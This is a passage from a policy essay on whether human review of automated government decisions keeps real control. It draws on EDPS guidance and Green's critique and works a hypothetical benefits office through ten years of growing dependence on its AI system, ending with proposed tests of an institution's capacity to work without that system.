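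Sometimes people have too little time to intervene. The Parliament Magazine describes the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car had driven itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted the person behind the wheel 0.2 seconds before the collision. An office worker has more time but can face the same difficulty of suddenly having to judge a situation that a machine has been handling.

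Officials who have the authority to override a system may also find it hard to use. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, examines this problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A wrong override counts as the official's own mistake, while accepting a bad recommendation counts as following procedure, so some officials stop overriding the system. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) summarizes the EDPS's advice as saying that officials should be able to act "without fear of repercussions". An employer could help by investigating wrongly accepted recommendations as seriously as wrong overrides.

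### Whether separate reviews add up to control

Even if every reviewer had enough time and nobody feared punishment, reviewers would still decide one case at a time, while someone else chose the system, the data and the rules it applied. In the Commission's experiment, the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions, but not bias against particular nationalities. The choice of system thus affected the outcome in a way that the reviewers' vigilance did not, so whoever bought the system had more influence over the pattern of decisions than the professionals who made them.

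In 2020, control over the grading of Britain's school exams came from outside the decision process. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's outside advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Students protested, and the government withdrew the grades within days. They could act together because they were all harmed at once and knew the cause. People who lose influence over ten years, through hundreds of systems, would have no single event to alert them to the loss.

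### Green's critique and better-designed oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that most evidence contradicts the assumption behind all of them, that people can oversee algorithms reliably. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override the recommendations of risk-assessment software, but frequently to detain people it recommended releasing.

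His second argument is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a bad system acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than its staff, then answer critics by pointing to the staff who check it. If something goes wrong, those staff get the blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man over a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. This weakens the hope that oversight keeps somebody answerable, since that person may be a junior official rather than the minister or supplier who made the choice.

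Green doesn't want to remove the human reviewers, but he wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a particular decision and to test with real practitioners whether people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use. This would give citizens a say when an agency adopts a system, which reviewing individual decisions can't do. But it wouldn't necessarily prevent gradual disempowerment. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make decisions that need little discretion, with little or no human involvement. A legislature could approve many such systems for good reasons and leave few officials who still know how to do the work.

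In its checklist for EU institutions, the EDPS (2026) defends human oversight but says its effectiveness depends on how organizations design it. High-risk uses need formal and fail-safe procedures, according to the EDPS. It also suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organization should treat the system as if it decided alone. That would reduce the benefit of adding a token reviewer.

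Green reports that automation bias persists after training, which makes Article 14's emphasis on awareness look weak. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and the organizations that use it. Having officials record their own decision before they see the machine's may help more than telling them to be careful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes this further by having a person and an AI system judge each case independently, with another person deciding if they disagree. The paper reports that combining independent judgments makes decisions more accurate than giving people AI advice.

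Explanations of AI recommendations have had mixed results. Green cites studies in which they made people trust wrong recommendations more, but *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) concludes from a parole experiment that explanations about fairness made decisions fairer. Both findings can be true, because an explanation might draw attention to unfair treatment and still make a factual error more convincing.

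Green thinks better design will improve oversight but probably not fully fix it. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. His strongest claims now look somewhat too general, because experts who do their own work show weaker bias. Yet the defenders' best designs require people to judge cases independently, so the agency loses much of the time it bought the system to save.

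### A benefits office with 200 cases a day

In a hypothetical benefits office, one official who approves 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each case, or 2.1 minutes after an hour for breaks and meetings.

Suppose deciding a claim properly from the documents takes 20 minutes. The official could decide 21 claims a day that way, so before the office bought the system, it needed ten officials to handle 200 claims a day. If she now examines 16 claims fully, she spends 320 minutes on them and has about 33 seconds for each of the other 184.

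If the system gets 5% of claims wrong, it makes ten errors a day. A random sample of sixteen claims would contain 0.8 of these errors on average, and the official would miss most of the others unless they were obvious. She would catch more if the system flagged doubtful claims, as the EDPS recommends. It could flag claims with conflicting income records, for example, but its flags would then also determine which claims she thinks about.

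A more accurate system makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because she has good reason to expect that the next recommendation is correct. If the system errs on one claim in 1,000, the office makes one mistake a week, and her random checks would find one about every three months. Claimants benefit from the lower error rate, and a rule concerned only with their individual rights might reasonably let her check less.

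The office can comply with the law throughout. The official has training, access to the documents, a button that stops the system and the authority to override it. She changes a few results when she finds mistakes, so the office can argue that her involvement is real under Article 22. A strict regulator might reject a 33-second review as token. The office could then hire more reviewers, which would give each claim more time but wouldn't teach anyone to decide claims without the system.

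Over ten years, the officials who used to decide claims themselves retire, and their successors have only reviewed the software's recommendations. Legislators add exceptions and special rates to the benefit rules because the software handles them easily, so a claim that once took a person 20 minutes now takes an hour. The minister then objects to how the software treats disabled applicants and wants to switch it off. The official who reviews its recommendations could decide seven claims a day by hand, so the backlog would grow by 193 a day and reach almost 3,900 in four working weeks, while people waited for rent and food money.

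So nobody presses the button, and the minister accepts the supplier's offer to change the system in six months, on the supplier's terms. A person approved every decision in those ten years, and the approvals could all have been lawful and correct. Yet the office can no longer make decisions without the system, so it has lost much of its power to bargain over what the system does.

### What a rule against gradual loss would measure

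Existing mandates cover whether a person could have intervened in a particular decision, but a rule aimed at gradual loss of control would test whether the institution could still function if it stopped following the AI's recommendations.

| What to measure | How to test it | Result in the benefits office after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity without the system | Switch it off for a day and count the claims that staff decide | 7 of 200 |
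| Skill | Have officials decide some claims before they see a recommendation, and track their accuracy | Probably poor, since none has done it before |
| Detection of errors | Add test claims with known mistakes | At most 3.5% if only random full checks find them, since the official can fully check 7 of 200 claims |
| Control over the rules | Time how long the office needs to change a criterion | Six months, and only with the supplier's help |
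| Dependence across government | Combine the results from all offices | Unknown, because nobody collects them |

The first test resembles the stress tests that central banks adopted after the financial crisis. An office could run it on old claims so that no payments would be delayed. The second test would also preserve the skill it measures. If each day the official in the first year decided ten random claims before seeing the recommendations, those ten would take 200 minutes and leave about 70 seconds for each of the other 190. She could compare her answer with the recommendation before making each decision final, so her practice need not harm claimants.

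Such a rule would also need a fixed minimum. For instance, every benefits office might have to be able to decide a quarter of its claims without AI. If that quarter came to 50 claims a day and each took 20 minutes, an office would need three officials, two more than it employs with the AI system and seven fewer than it had before. If benefit rules became so complicated that each claim took an hour, the office would need eight officials, so the government would have a reason to keep the rules simple.

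The main objection is cost. An office that never loses its system will have paid for skills it didn't use, and Narayanan and Kapoor might prefer to spend the money on making the system easier to correct. A government that expects competition to keep making automation cheaper would also be tempted to lower the minimum whenever budgets are tight. But a minimum lets the office keep most of the savings from automation, unlike a rule that reserves every decision for a person.

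Measurement across a whole economy is less developed. California has taken a small step with SB 951, which Newsom signed together with the dismissal law. From January 2027, employers that announce mass layoffs caused substantially by AI must report how many people are affected, in which occupations, and which of their tasks AI will take over. The state will publish summaries, but these will not cover employers that shrink by not replacing people who retire, as the benefits office did.
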